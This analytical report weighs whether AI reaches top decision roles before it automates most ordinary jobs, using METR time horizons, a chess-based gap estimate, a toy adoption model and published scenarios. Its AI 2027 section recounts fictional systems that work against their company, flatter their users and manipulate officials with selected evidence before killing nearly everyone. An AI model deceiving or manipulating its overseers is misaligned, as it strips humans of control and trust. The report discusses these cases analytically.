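The starting point is uncertain because METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR can estimate it only if the model fails enough tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR can tell that the model's horizon is longer than the longest tasks, but not how much longer.

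It is also unclear what time horizon would amount to human-level ability. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to think that AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time before it could replace a company's programmers. In April he reduced this to one year. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were questioning in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work. A time horizon also can't show whether AI is superhuman, because AI could finish a year-long project without doing it better than the best people would.

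Epoch's index avoids some of these problems by combining many kinds of test. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the index showed little sign of a new acceleration by September 2026.

Newer evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up research there. In September the company reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research pace. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). This is compatible with Anthropic's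 report, since 1.7 is less than 2.

METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. With the same 80% share, AI's own contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4. The public index might also be slow to show an acceleration, because it covers only models that Epoch can test, and companies may keep their newest models internal for months.

Most forecasters in a 2025 METR study thought it unlikely that the computing power used for AI, adjusted for better software, would be growing at three times its old pace by 2029. Experts gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%.

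### A rough estimate from chess

None of these measures gives the length of the capability gap directly. One way to estimate it is to look at how much AI had to improve in another field to go from ordinary human ability to the very best. In his podcast with Barnett on AI timelines, Erdil estimates that chess AI needed about 100,000 times more computing power to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion, counting better software as extra computing power.

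Suppose that management has a similar range. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, companies have increased the computing power used to train leading models by a factor of 4–5 a year, and software efficiency has grown about threefold. Together that makes about 13.5-fold growth a year, so a 100,000-fold increase would take

ln(100,000) / ln(13.5) ≈ 4.4 years.

If AI makes software progress m times as fast, the threefold yearly gain becomes 3^m. The table shows what happens to the gap.

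| Pace of software progress | Training power grows 4.5-fold a year | Training power stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 4.4 years | 10.5 years |
| 1.7 times as fast | 3.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 3 times as fast | 2.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 times as fast | 0.9 years | 1.0 year |

Chess may be a poor guide to management. An average club player is further from the champion than a competent chief executive is from the best, which biases the estimates towards being too long. But superhuman AI has to be clearly better than the best people, and strategic advice is harder to check than a chess move, which biases them towards being too short. The last column may be too optimistic, because many past software improvements helped only in larger models. Still, the table makes a gap of a few weeks hard to justify without a very large acceleration. A gap of several decades is also hard to justify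 if present trends continue and management skill improves with computing power as chess skill did.

### Forecasts of the gap

The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, forecasts several milestones separately. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as AI that fully automates coding, and superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, an interval of three years and two months.

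The forecast implies a capability gap somewhat shorter than three years. An automated coder only has to write software, and AI that can do every kind of office work as well as a professional would probably come later, partway through those three years. The difference between the two dates is also only a rough guide to the model's most likely interval. If the automated coder comes early because research is going well, superintelligence would probably follow faster.

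The group has since moved its dates earlier. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after METR's estimate, everyone who wrote the update forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance slightly below 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

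Forecasts that move by years within a few months are weak evidence, even when the forecasters have good reasons to change them. In January 2026, many people were moving their dates the other way, to later years. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, attributed this to AI's uneven performance and the "enormous inertia" of the real world, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

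In 2025, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job to be about 30 years away, partly because of AI's weak agency. Claude had taken about 72 hours to get through an early cave in a Pokémon game, even though it knew the published instructions. That evidence is now old, and Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Even if AI does take 30 years to match people at everything, it could then overtake them within months.

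AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 predicted a much slower transition from human-level to superhuman AI. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That leaves a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen. The survey predates ChatGPT and the agents that now do much of AI companies' programming, so its results deserve less weight today.

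### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Katja Grace and colleagues report AI Impacts' next survey, conducted in 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast of the 2,778 researchers who responded gives a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast chance that all occupations will be fully automatable does not reach 50% until 2116.

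An adoption lag can't explain the 69 years between the two dates, because respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. If machines could do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply, they could do the surgeon's job. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. People asked about tasks may think of separate pieces of work, such as reading a scan, while people asked about occupations may picture a surgeon whom patients trust and a hospital can hold responsible. The answers also change quickly. The corresponding dates in the 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164, so they moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year.

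Both dates concern only what machines could do, so neither is a forecast of when AI will automate most ordinary jobs. The survey is more useful as evidence that even experts answer very differently when the same change is described in terms of jobs.

### Superhuman at some things only

A single date for superhuman AI can be misleading because AI improves faster at some skills than others. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where answers are quick to check, long before it does so generally.

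AI research has many quick tests, so the feedback loop could depend mainly on skills that matter little to a head of government. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Narrow capabilities alone can keep the loop going. If successive software improvements add less and less to broad capabilities, AI research can accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

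AI judgement also shows some signs of improving. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices about what to do next in a research project with Claude's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing the next experiment takes judgement, but a researcher usually learns the result much sooner than a minister learns whether a pension reform has worked.

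If AI progress sped up only on work that can be checked quickly, it would help automate payroll well before it produced a superhuman adviser on acquisitions. Employers could then replace many office workers while leaders still had good reasons to overrule AI. But the speedup would do little to automate cleaning or nursing, so the automation of most ordinary jobs could also remain far off.

The narrow acceleration might broaden. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on tests could discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples and keep learning while it works. A leader's largest decisions provide few examples to learn from, so such a discovery could take AI's strategic judgement from mediocre to superhuman much faster than its past record implies.

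## Working out the order with numbers

Which milestone comes first depends on three lengths of time, and a small model shows how they trade off. Its inputs are illustrative round numbers, not forecasts, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow and change.

Human-level AI arrives in year 0. The model then needs three quantities:

- G, the capability gap, is the number of years until AI is superhuman.
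- A, the adoption lag at the top, is how many more years pass before leaders in most top decision roles normally follow AI's recommendations.
- L is the year in which machines have taken over half of ordinary jobs.

Leaders reach their milestone in year G + A, so the top comes first if

G + A < L.

G and A are inputs to the model, while L is calculated from how fast machines take over jobs. Suppose that 40% of ordinary jobs are done on a computer and 60% are physical. Machines take over the computer jobs at a steady rate of 5% of all ordinary jobs a year, from year 0 to year 8. They take over the physical jobs at 2.5% of all ordinary jobs a year, from year 6 to year 30.

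| Year | Computer jobs automated | Physical jobs automated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 8 | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 14 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 30 | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The total reaches half in year 10, so L = 10. Automating computer work alone isn't enough, because office jobs make up only 40% of ordinary jobs. Another 10% of ordinary jobs has to come from physical work. Robots don't have to be very versatile for this, since they need to take over only one physical job in six.

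The pace of office automation has little effect on L. If machines took over all the computer jobs in four years instead of eight, L would still be 10, because the timing of the milestone would then depend on the robots. L would also be 10 if automating the computer jobs took ten years.

### Five cases

| Case | G | A | Leadership milestone | L | Jobs automated by then | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
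| Fast | 2 | 2 | Year 4 | 10 | 20% | Top |
| Slow | 12 | 2 | Year 14 | 10 | 60% | Jobs |
| Resistance at the top | 2 | 10 | Year 12 | 10 | 55% | Jobs |
| Faster robots | 2 | 2 | Year 4 | 7.3 | 25% | Top |
| Early deference | – | 2 | Year 2 | 10 | 10% | Top |

The fast and slow cases differ only in the capability gap. With A at two years, the break-even gap is 10 − 2 = 8 years. If AI takes less than eight years to go from human-level to superhuman, it reaches top decision roles before it automates most ordinary jobs. If it takes longer, the order reverses.

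A two-year gap is a little shorter than the 2.4 years the chess comparison gives if AI triples the pace of software progress. It is also close to the AI Futures Project's dates, which imply a gap of somewhat under three years. A 12-year gap is slightly longer than the 10.5 years the chess comparison gives if AI doesn't speed up research at all and companies stop adding training power. Gaps below eight years therefore look more likely than longer ones, though the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 seem to have expected a much longer gap.

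A two-year adoption lag is harder to defend. The United Arab Emirates took about 15 months just to get from announcing an AI adviser for its cabinet to launching the current one, and ministers who have an adviser don't necessarily follow its advice.

Resistance could easily make the lag much longer. In the earlier example, where all leaders refuse to follow AI until they leave office, the lag was 6.6 years if three quarters of their successors followed AI. If only 62% did, the lag would be about ten years, as in the resistance case. With a lag that long, even a capability gap of zero would produce no better than a tie.

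In the faster-robots case, machines start on the physical jobs in year 2 instead of year 6 and still need 24 years for all of them. L falls to about 7.3, but the order in the fast case stays the same. To reverse it, robots would have to take over 30% of all ordinary jobs between years 2 and 4, or roughly 50 million jobs in the United States alone. Today's robots still struggle in a hotel room, so even a start in year 2 assumes a lot of progress.

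If leaders defer to AI early, G drops out of the calculation because they don't wait for superhuman AI. Most human advisers are no better than a competent professional, and leaders follow them all the time, so a president could plausibly follow AI that is only that good. What executives told SAP also suggests that leaders would defer early. If they do, AI will reach top decision roles before it automates most ordinary jobs, even if superhuman AI takes another fifty years.

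### The break-even gap

The table gives the break-even gap, L − A, in years for three values of L and three of A. The 17 in the last row comes from AT&T's telephone exchanges. The company took about 17 years from its first dial installation to convert half of its system.

| | A = 2 | A = 6.6 | A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 7.3 | 5.3 | 0.7 | Jobs always first |
| L = 10 | 8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| L = 17 | 15 | 10.4 | 7 |

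An extra year of A changes the result as much as an extra year of G. Forecasters have studied AI's progress extensively but have hardly studied how long leaders will hold out, so new evidence about A would probably help most. When L is 10 and A is 2, the top comes first for every gap in the chess comparison except the longest. If A is 6.6 instead, the top comes first for some of those gaps and ordinary jobs come first for others.

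L matters just as much, and it depends mainly on when robots become useful and how many jobs need them. The model's 40% share for computer jobs is open to question. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites official data that put more than 100 million Americans in cognitive or knowledge-based roles in December 2024, which is about 60% of all jobs. If the model's shares were reversed, to 60% computer jobs and 40% physical jobs, L would fall to 6.5 and the break-even gap to 4.5 years. Automation of office work could then reach half of all jobs in year 6.7 without any robots.

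The lower share is still the safer assumption, because a category that broad probably includes nurses, teachers and shop managers, whose work is largely mental but also requires them to be there in person.

### Automation in published economic models

Economists have built more elaborate models of automation, which can be used to check the structure of this one. None of those discussed here forecasts when leaders will start to follow AI's advice.

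The even pace of automation has some support in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on C, the computing power behind the leading AI systems after counting better software as extra power. Automation begins to rise at a level C₀ and is complete at a level T. Between them the share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀),

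where f₀ is the share at the start. Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount to f. If C grows by the same factor every year, automation therefore proceeds in a straight line, as in the small model. In *GATE* itself growth needn't be so steady, since automation makes the economy richer and a richer economy invests more in AI.

*GATE* does not distinguish cognitive from manual tasks, and lists this as a limitation. Bara (2025) builds a model around that distinction in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. In his example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power to automate as an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

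The wait between those dates depends heavily on the growth rate, and 22% is very low for AI. The wait is

ln(10⁷) / ln(growth factor),

or 81 years at 22% growth, 23 years if computing power doubles every year, and 11 years if it grows 4.5-fold, as the power used to train leading models has. In the small model, machines are halfway through the computer jobs in year 4 and halfway through the physical jobs in year 18, a difference of 14 years. That is well within the range, but the agreement is weak support. Bara calls his parameters rough estimates, and robots also need hands, batteries and factories, which more computing power doesn't directly supply. He also allows for physical tasks that machines can never do. In the small model, such tasks would put the jobs milestone out of reach only if more than five in six physical jobs depended on them.

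By historical standards, an L of ten years is fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 72% in 2000. People therefore did 67% of the tasks at the start and 28% at the end, so in fifty years machines took over

(67 − 28) / 67 ≈ 58%

of the work that people had been doing. Measured in tasks, the United States has already been through something like the jobs milestone, and unemployment was low at the end of it. The estimate is shaky, though. The two economists had ChatGPT list the tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one, which they themselves call a "heroic measurement".

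They also simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, machines at first take over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines everywhere start to improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the figure is 4%. At constant rates, half of the remaining tasks would be gone after

ln 2 / 0.017 ≈ 41 years or ln 2 / 0.04 ≈ 17 years.

The times in their simulations are shorter because automation speeds up as it goes. Even so, an L of 17 would reverse the order in the slow case: the leadership milestone would come first, in year 14, despite a capability gap of 12 years.

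Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) covers a much wider range. In its business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so automating half of all tasks would take 69 years. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years and within five years, respectively. Korinek and Suh took those two timelines from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AI might match people, so they are not separate evidence about speed.

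These timelines all start now, while L starts at human-level AI, which should make automation faster than in the past, so the historical rates are probably too slow for L. But even when AI can do a warehouse worker's job, someone still has to build the robots, and ten years is not long for that.

### A check from economists' forecasts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff and other groups about the American labour force. In one scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even then, the experts expect the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or want one, to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, around 10 million jobs, to AI.

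The small model gives a very different result. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, machines would have taken over 75% of today's jobs, about 128 million, by 2050. That is compatible with the experts' forecast only if new jobs replaced more than nine in ten of those lost. More likely, the experts expect much slower automation, which would raise L and make it more likely that AI reaches top roles first. Their forecasts also vary a lot. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* puts the low end of the economists' range for the same scenario at 45.5% participation, which would mean a labour force about 27% smaller for the same population.

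Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. So people could agree on G and still differ widely on L.

### Advisers and workers in the models

Korinek and Suh include something like A, a separate and later schedule on which society automates tasks that machines can already do. They name priests, judges and lawmakers as jobs that people may keep for themselves. They expect some of these delays to end once machines are so much better that leaving the work to people becomes hard to defend, for example if AI judges proved far less biased. This supports counting A from superhuman AI rather than from year 0. It also suggests that A should be shorter than their delays, because a lawmaker can start following AI without giving up her seat.

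Ide and Talamàs come closest to modelling the order itself. In their firms, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones. AI that knows about as much as the routine workers pushes people up into problem-solving. AI that knows as much as the problem-solvers pushes people down into routine work. Which end of the firm AI takes over therefore depends on how capable it is when it arrives. (Their problem-solvers are experts of all kinds, and few would hold top decision roles.)

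Their results also depend on whether AI may act or only advise. If a law or a technical weakness restricts it to advice, it doesn't compete with people for routine work. L could then be decades away even if leaders followed its advice every day, and AI would reach top decision roles first at almost any value of G.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no automation before year 0, but in *GATE* automation climbs steadily until AI can do everything, so much of it happens before AI reaches human level. A head start on office work makes little difference. If machines had already taken over half of the computer jobs by year 0 and took over the rest evenly by year 8, L would still be 10. A head start on physical jobs matters much more. If self-driving vehicles and similar machines had replaced 5% of all ordinary jobs before year 0, L would fall to 8 and the break-even gap to six years.

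New jobs don't affect L, because the jobs milestone counts only jobs that exist today. But they greatly affect how people experience that milestone, as the half-century after 1950 shows. Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs offer lasting protection from very capable AI. They point out that a new occupation such as writing chatbot prompts consists of old mental tasks, such as reading and judging a text, which AI may already be able to do.

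The calculation also leaves out wages. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task only when a machine does it more cheaply than a person. If a cleaner costs a hotel $20 an hour and a robot does the same work for $15, the hotel buys the robot. But if millions of former clerks are looking for cleaning jobs and the wage drops to $12, the hotel keeps its cleaners. Fast office automation could therefore delay the robots and push L back.

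The same reasoning applies to countries where wages are already low, which also tend to have less office work. If only 20% of a country's jobs were computer jobs, L would be 15 on the same schedule, and AI would reach top decision roles first even in the slow case. The country's ministers could buy the same AI advice as ministers elsewhere.

Finally, the model treats G, A and L as independent, and they probably aren't. Superhuman AI might design better robots, so a short G could shorten L. Chief executives who follow AI's advice might automate faster. Automating lower-level jobs could also increase AI's role at the top. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that firms that automate beginners' tasks also remove the work through which future managers learn their trade. Companies short of experienced managers may then have little choice but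 to rely on AI.

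## How published scenarios order the two events

The small model represents leaders and employers only by rates and dates. A detailed scenario also has to cover who gets the best AI first, why a minister comes to trust it, and what voters do about the layoffs. Writers answer these questions very differently, and their answers affect which of the two milestones comes first.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a whistleblower reveals signs that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and OpenBrain builds a more transparent series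 of systems called Safer.

| Date | Leaders' use of AI | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | – | AI takes some jobs and creates others; junior programmers struggle |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 starts to advise OpenBrain's leadership on strategy | – |
| July 2027 | – | Companies almost stop hiring new programmers |
| October 2027 | – | AI does 25% of the remote jobs of 2024; unemployment is up one point in a year |
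| December 2027 (race) | Cabinet-level officials and powerful members of Congress consult Agent-5 | – |
| February 2028 (slowdown) | OpenBrain's chief executive runs most decisions past Safer-3; the President asks it about geopolitics | Job losses accelerate |
| Mid-2028 (race) | The authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations | Agent-5 goes on public release and people lose their jobs |
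| Late 2029 (race) | Leaders only go through the motions | So do managers; many people live on a basic income |

In the race ending, AI reaches top decision roles by mid-2028, at least in the American government, and machines have taken over most jobs by late 2029. Few people have lost their jobs when officials begin to rely on Agent-5. If people could do 40% of ordinary jobs remotely (the small model's share for computer jobs), AI would by then be doing about

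0.25 × 0.40 = 10%

of ordinary jobs.

The date for jobs looks early, even on the story's own figures. New factories in America and China are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In the small model, after software has taken the office work, robots still have to fill 10% of ordinary jobs, or about 17 million in the United States. If each robot replaced one worker, that would take 17 months at a constant rate, or about a year if production doubled annually. But this assumes that every robot goes to an American employer, while in the story most of the new capacity goes into building more factories. One robot working around the clock might replace several people, which would reduce the number needed. A long delay would mean the milestone is never reached, because the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

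In AI 2027, AI reaches top decision roles first partly because progress is so fast. OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. OpenBrain also keeps its best systems to itself and lets senior officials use Agent-5 about six months before ordinary employers can buy it. This gives government a head start that has nothing to do with how hard leadership is for AI.

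That head start could easily disappear. In the story, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, but when the team checked its predictions in early 2026, it found the leading companies were at most about two months apart. A company with rivals that close has a strong reason to sell its best system quickly.

The story's account of how trust develops is plausible at first. OpenBrain's executives doubt Agent-3's advice until it builds a good record on short-term decisions. It is less useful on decisions whose effects are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. This is the same feedback problem that makes strategy hard to learn. A year later, leaders accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends, including on questions that take years to settle. Agent-5 persuades them by supplying the evidence it knows would reassure the committee. Officials who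 refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do.

The leaders' deference to Agent-5 is the weakest step in this order of events. In October 2027, Congress is issuing subpoenas and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. For leaders to defer so completely within months, Agent-5 has to be extraordinarily persuasive. AI 2027 acknowledges that by this point it is guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than the best people, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

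Leaders also turn to AI early in the slowdown ending, so the order doesn't depend on the committee's vote. Safer-3 gives the President three strategies for dealing with China, and he chooses one after consulting his advisers. By June 2028, AI systems in effect steer the negotiations on both sides. The team told Lawfare that the committee ends up in control in this ending because it chooses the AI's goals, whereas no human is in control in the race ending. Leaders could follow AI's advice on almost everything and still decide what goals it serves. But both endings share the same early history of very fast progress, so their agreement isn't independent support for the order.

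### How the scenario has held up

In the podcast episode *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the AI 2027 team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific story can be valuable even if it is unlikely to come true. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

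AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first part of the story with what happened and puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on one programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the story predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The 65% depends on how the team combined the predictions, since a plain average across predictions gives 75%. AI's effect on the speed of research fell especially far short of the prediction, but a reply at Second Thoughts attributes most of this to a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start.

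In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before, which shifts the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Its forecasts have since moved earlier again, and the latest date for a superhuman AI researcher is back in 2027, as in the story.

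A two-year transition equals the capability gap in the model's fast case, so the slower dates alone don't change the order. But the grading tests only the speed of AI progress. The story's 2025 section contains no predictions about ministers deferring to AI or employers replacing their staff, so it provides no evidence about the adoption lag at the top. The first prediction about jobs, for late 2026, looks fairly good, since young workers in exposed occupations are struggling while total employment has held up.

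Sceptics don't expect AI to progress this quickly. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a blog post written in response, predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. If that is right, employers will have more time to automate jobs while leaders can still reasonably overrule AI.

### Replacement from the bottom up

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe what they call pyramid replacement. Companies first stop hiring for entry-level positions, then lay off workers in waves that move up the hierarchy as AI improves. Their summary of the argument gives no dates.

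The arithmetic of a hierarchy makes this a strong case for jobs coming first. Take a company with five levels, in which every manager supervises six people. It employs

1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555

people, of whom 83% are at the lowest level. If AI replaces people strictly from the bottom up, the company has lost half of its jobs when 60% of the lowest level is gone, before AI has replaced a single manager.

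But pyramid replacement concerns who loses their job, and a chief executive can follow AI's advice without losing hers. She might start following it in the same year her company stops hiring graduates. The company would then shrink from the bottom while AI gained real authority at the top, so the order of the layoffs would not show which milestone came first.

Payroll records fit the first step, but nobody has yet seen replacement move up the hierarchy. The Future of Life Institute podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) discusses the knowledge that experienced staff have never written down as a barrier to automation. In an office, replacement could stall below the first level of managers and still remove half of the jobs. The lack of capable robots is a bigger problem for the argument, because most of the lowest-level workers in a supermarket or warehouse do physical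 work.

The "curse" in the title is that once AI matters more to production than people do, powerful people have less reason to invest in the rest of the population, and today's power structures could become permanent. *AI 2027* makes the same point by comparing a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to a poor country with giant oil fields. In Drago and Laine's account, the people already at the top win, which assumes that AI keeps serving its owners.

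### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that the people at the top would stay in control. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take over.

Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, they say, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that depends on income tax does badly if its workers are sick or in revolt, while one funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to care whether its citizens are represented.

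Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to move decisions to AI along with the work. AI could choose investments and suppliers faster and better than people, so a company that insisted on close human oversight might be unable to compete. They think decision-makers at every level will face this pressure, and that those who resist will be replaced by those who don't. On this account, AI moves toward both milestones at the same time, though the paper gives no dates for either.

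The paper describes two possible results. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford basic needs.

Citizens can lose influence over their government even if a human president still makes every decision herself, and voters could still remove a president who follows AI on everything. The argument about taxes concerns citizens' influence, so it doesn't show that AI will steer their leaders. Only the argument about competition shows that, and competition is weaker between governments than between companies.

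The causes may also act in sequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work, leaving them unable to afford what they need to survive. In that version, job losses come first and cause the loss of control.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is probably the weakest step, because the people who lose their jobs are also voters and customers, and they could interrupt AI's progress long before they became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would make such resistance harder by using their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Whether the companies' influence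 would grow faster than public anger depends on politics and can't be predicted from the economic argument.

Another objection is based on the theory of comparative advantage, which implies that people can find work even when AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, and a person can write one report or cook five meals. The AI gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report, so both gain if the person cooks and the AI writes. But the theory doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an hour of AI time costs $1, the AI can cook five meals for 10 cents, and nobody will pay the person more than that for an hour of cooking. The objection works only while AI time is scarce or expensive.

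### Losing jobs and losing power as one process

*AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) argues that job loss and human extinction are in most likely cases the same problem. Job loss often seems the mild danger and extinction the severe one. The subtitle of *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, describes losing your job as possibly "the best-case scenario".

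People influence the world by being good at things like earning salaries, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace argues that if AI systems with their own goals are better at all of these, people will lose out in all of them, and unemployment is only the most visible loss. She finds it implausible that people could be unemployable but still do well at political strategy and persuasion. The exception is if AI cares about people and chooses to leave them power.

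She grants that losing access to jobs alone would be a terrible upheaval but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. Readers who disagreed with her gave this point more weight. One imagined a single person controlling all the AI in the world and argued that this person and their family would still have plenty to eat, so even total unemployment wouldn't kill everyone. The same reader said that if an AI started a nuclear war, unemployment would not be the cause. Another thought the real question was how hard it is to make AI do what its developers want. A third pointed out that an economic crisis and public outcry could lead to bans on AI, leaving many people out of work but humanity still in charge.

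If Grace is right, AI will have overtaken people in politics by the time people are unemployable. Her argument is compatible with either order of the two events. AI could reach top decision roles long before people become unemployable, or it could automate most ordinary jobs first, because that milestone falls far short of unemployability.

### How AI at the top could affect jobs

Once leaders normally follow AI's recommendations, its advice can change how soon the jobs milestone arrives but not which milestone came first. Suppose that in the model's fast case, leaders start following AI in year 4 and its advice leads them to build robots much faster, so machines take over physical jobs equal to 5% of all ordinary jobs each year instead of 2.5%. The jobs milestone then arrives in year 8 instead of year 10, still after the leadership milestone.

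AI's advice can affect which event comes first only while a minority of leaders follow it. If those few are chief executives of very large employers and AI advises them to automate quickly, they could replace much of the workforce before most other leaders start following its advice.

In *AI 2027*, AI advice mostly speeds up automation. The US and Chinese governments both set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and the usual regulations don't apply. Safer-3 also offers the President the option of a deal with China, which could include introducing AI more slowly and with less disruption, but he turns it down. AI advice could slow automation in this way only if leaders wanted to slow it.

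AI can also speed up automation by making it less painful. In both endings, AI systems in government manage the transition so well that workers are happy to be replaced. That would be a great achievement, but it would also remove the main political reason to slow automation.

### How job losses could affect the top

Job losses could lead to laws that affect the order of the two events, depending on what they restrict. A pause in AI development would delay superhuman AI, but employers could keep automating with existing systems. In the model's fast case, a pause of more than six years at human-level AI would put the jobs milestone first if robots kept improving on schedule. Limits on layoffs would instead delay the jobs milestone. If they halved the pace of office automation, that milestone would move from year 10 to year 13, and the break-even capability gap would rise from eight years to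 eleven.

California's September 2026 laws are a real example of a government responding to fears about AI at work. Laws like these would delay the jobs milestone slightly and the leadership milestone hardly at all, because they don't forbid layoffs or limit the advice a governor or chief executive can take.

In *AI 2027*, the same public anger precedes both of the committee's votes, which shows how uncertain the political response is. In the slowdown ending, Congress sends payments to displaced workers, and by the March 2028 primaries most voters want AI to stop. The committee then gives both major parties equal access to campaign advice from Safer-3, an AI, which candidates can use to win over these voters.

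This could easily happen outside fiction. Sudden mass layoffs would overload a government, making it easier for real authority to pass to an adviser. A finance minister with a week to design an income scheme for millions of people would be more likely to accept an AI's draft than one with a year. Early job losses could therefore bring AI into top decision roles sooner, even while voters demanded less AI.

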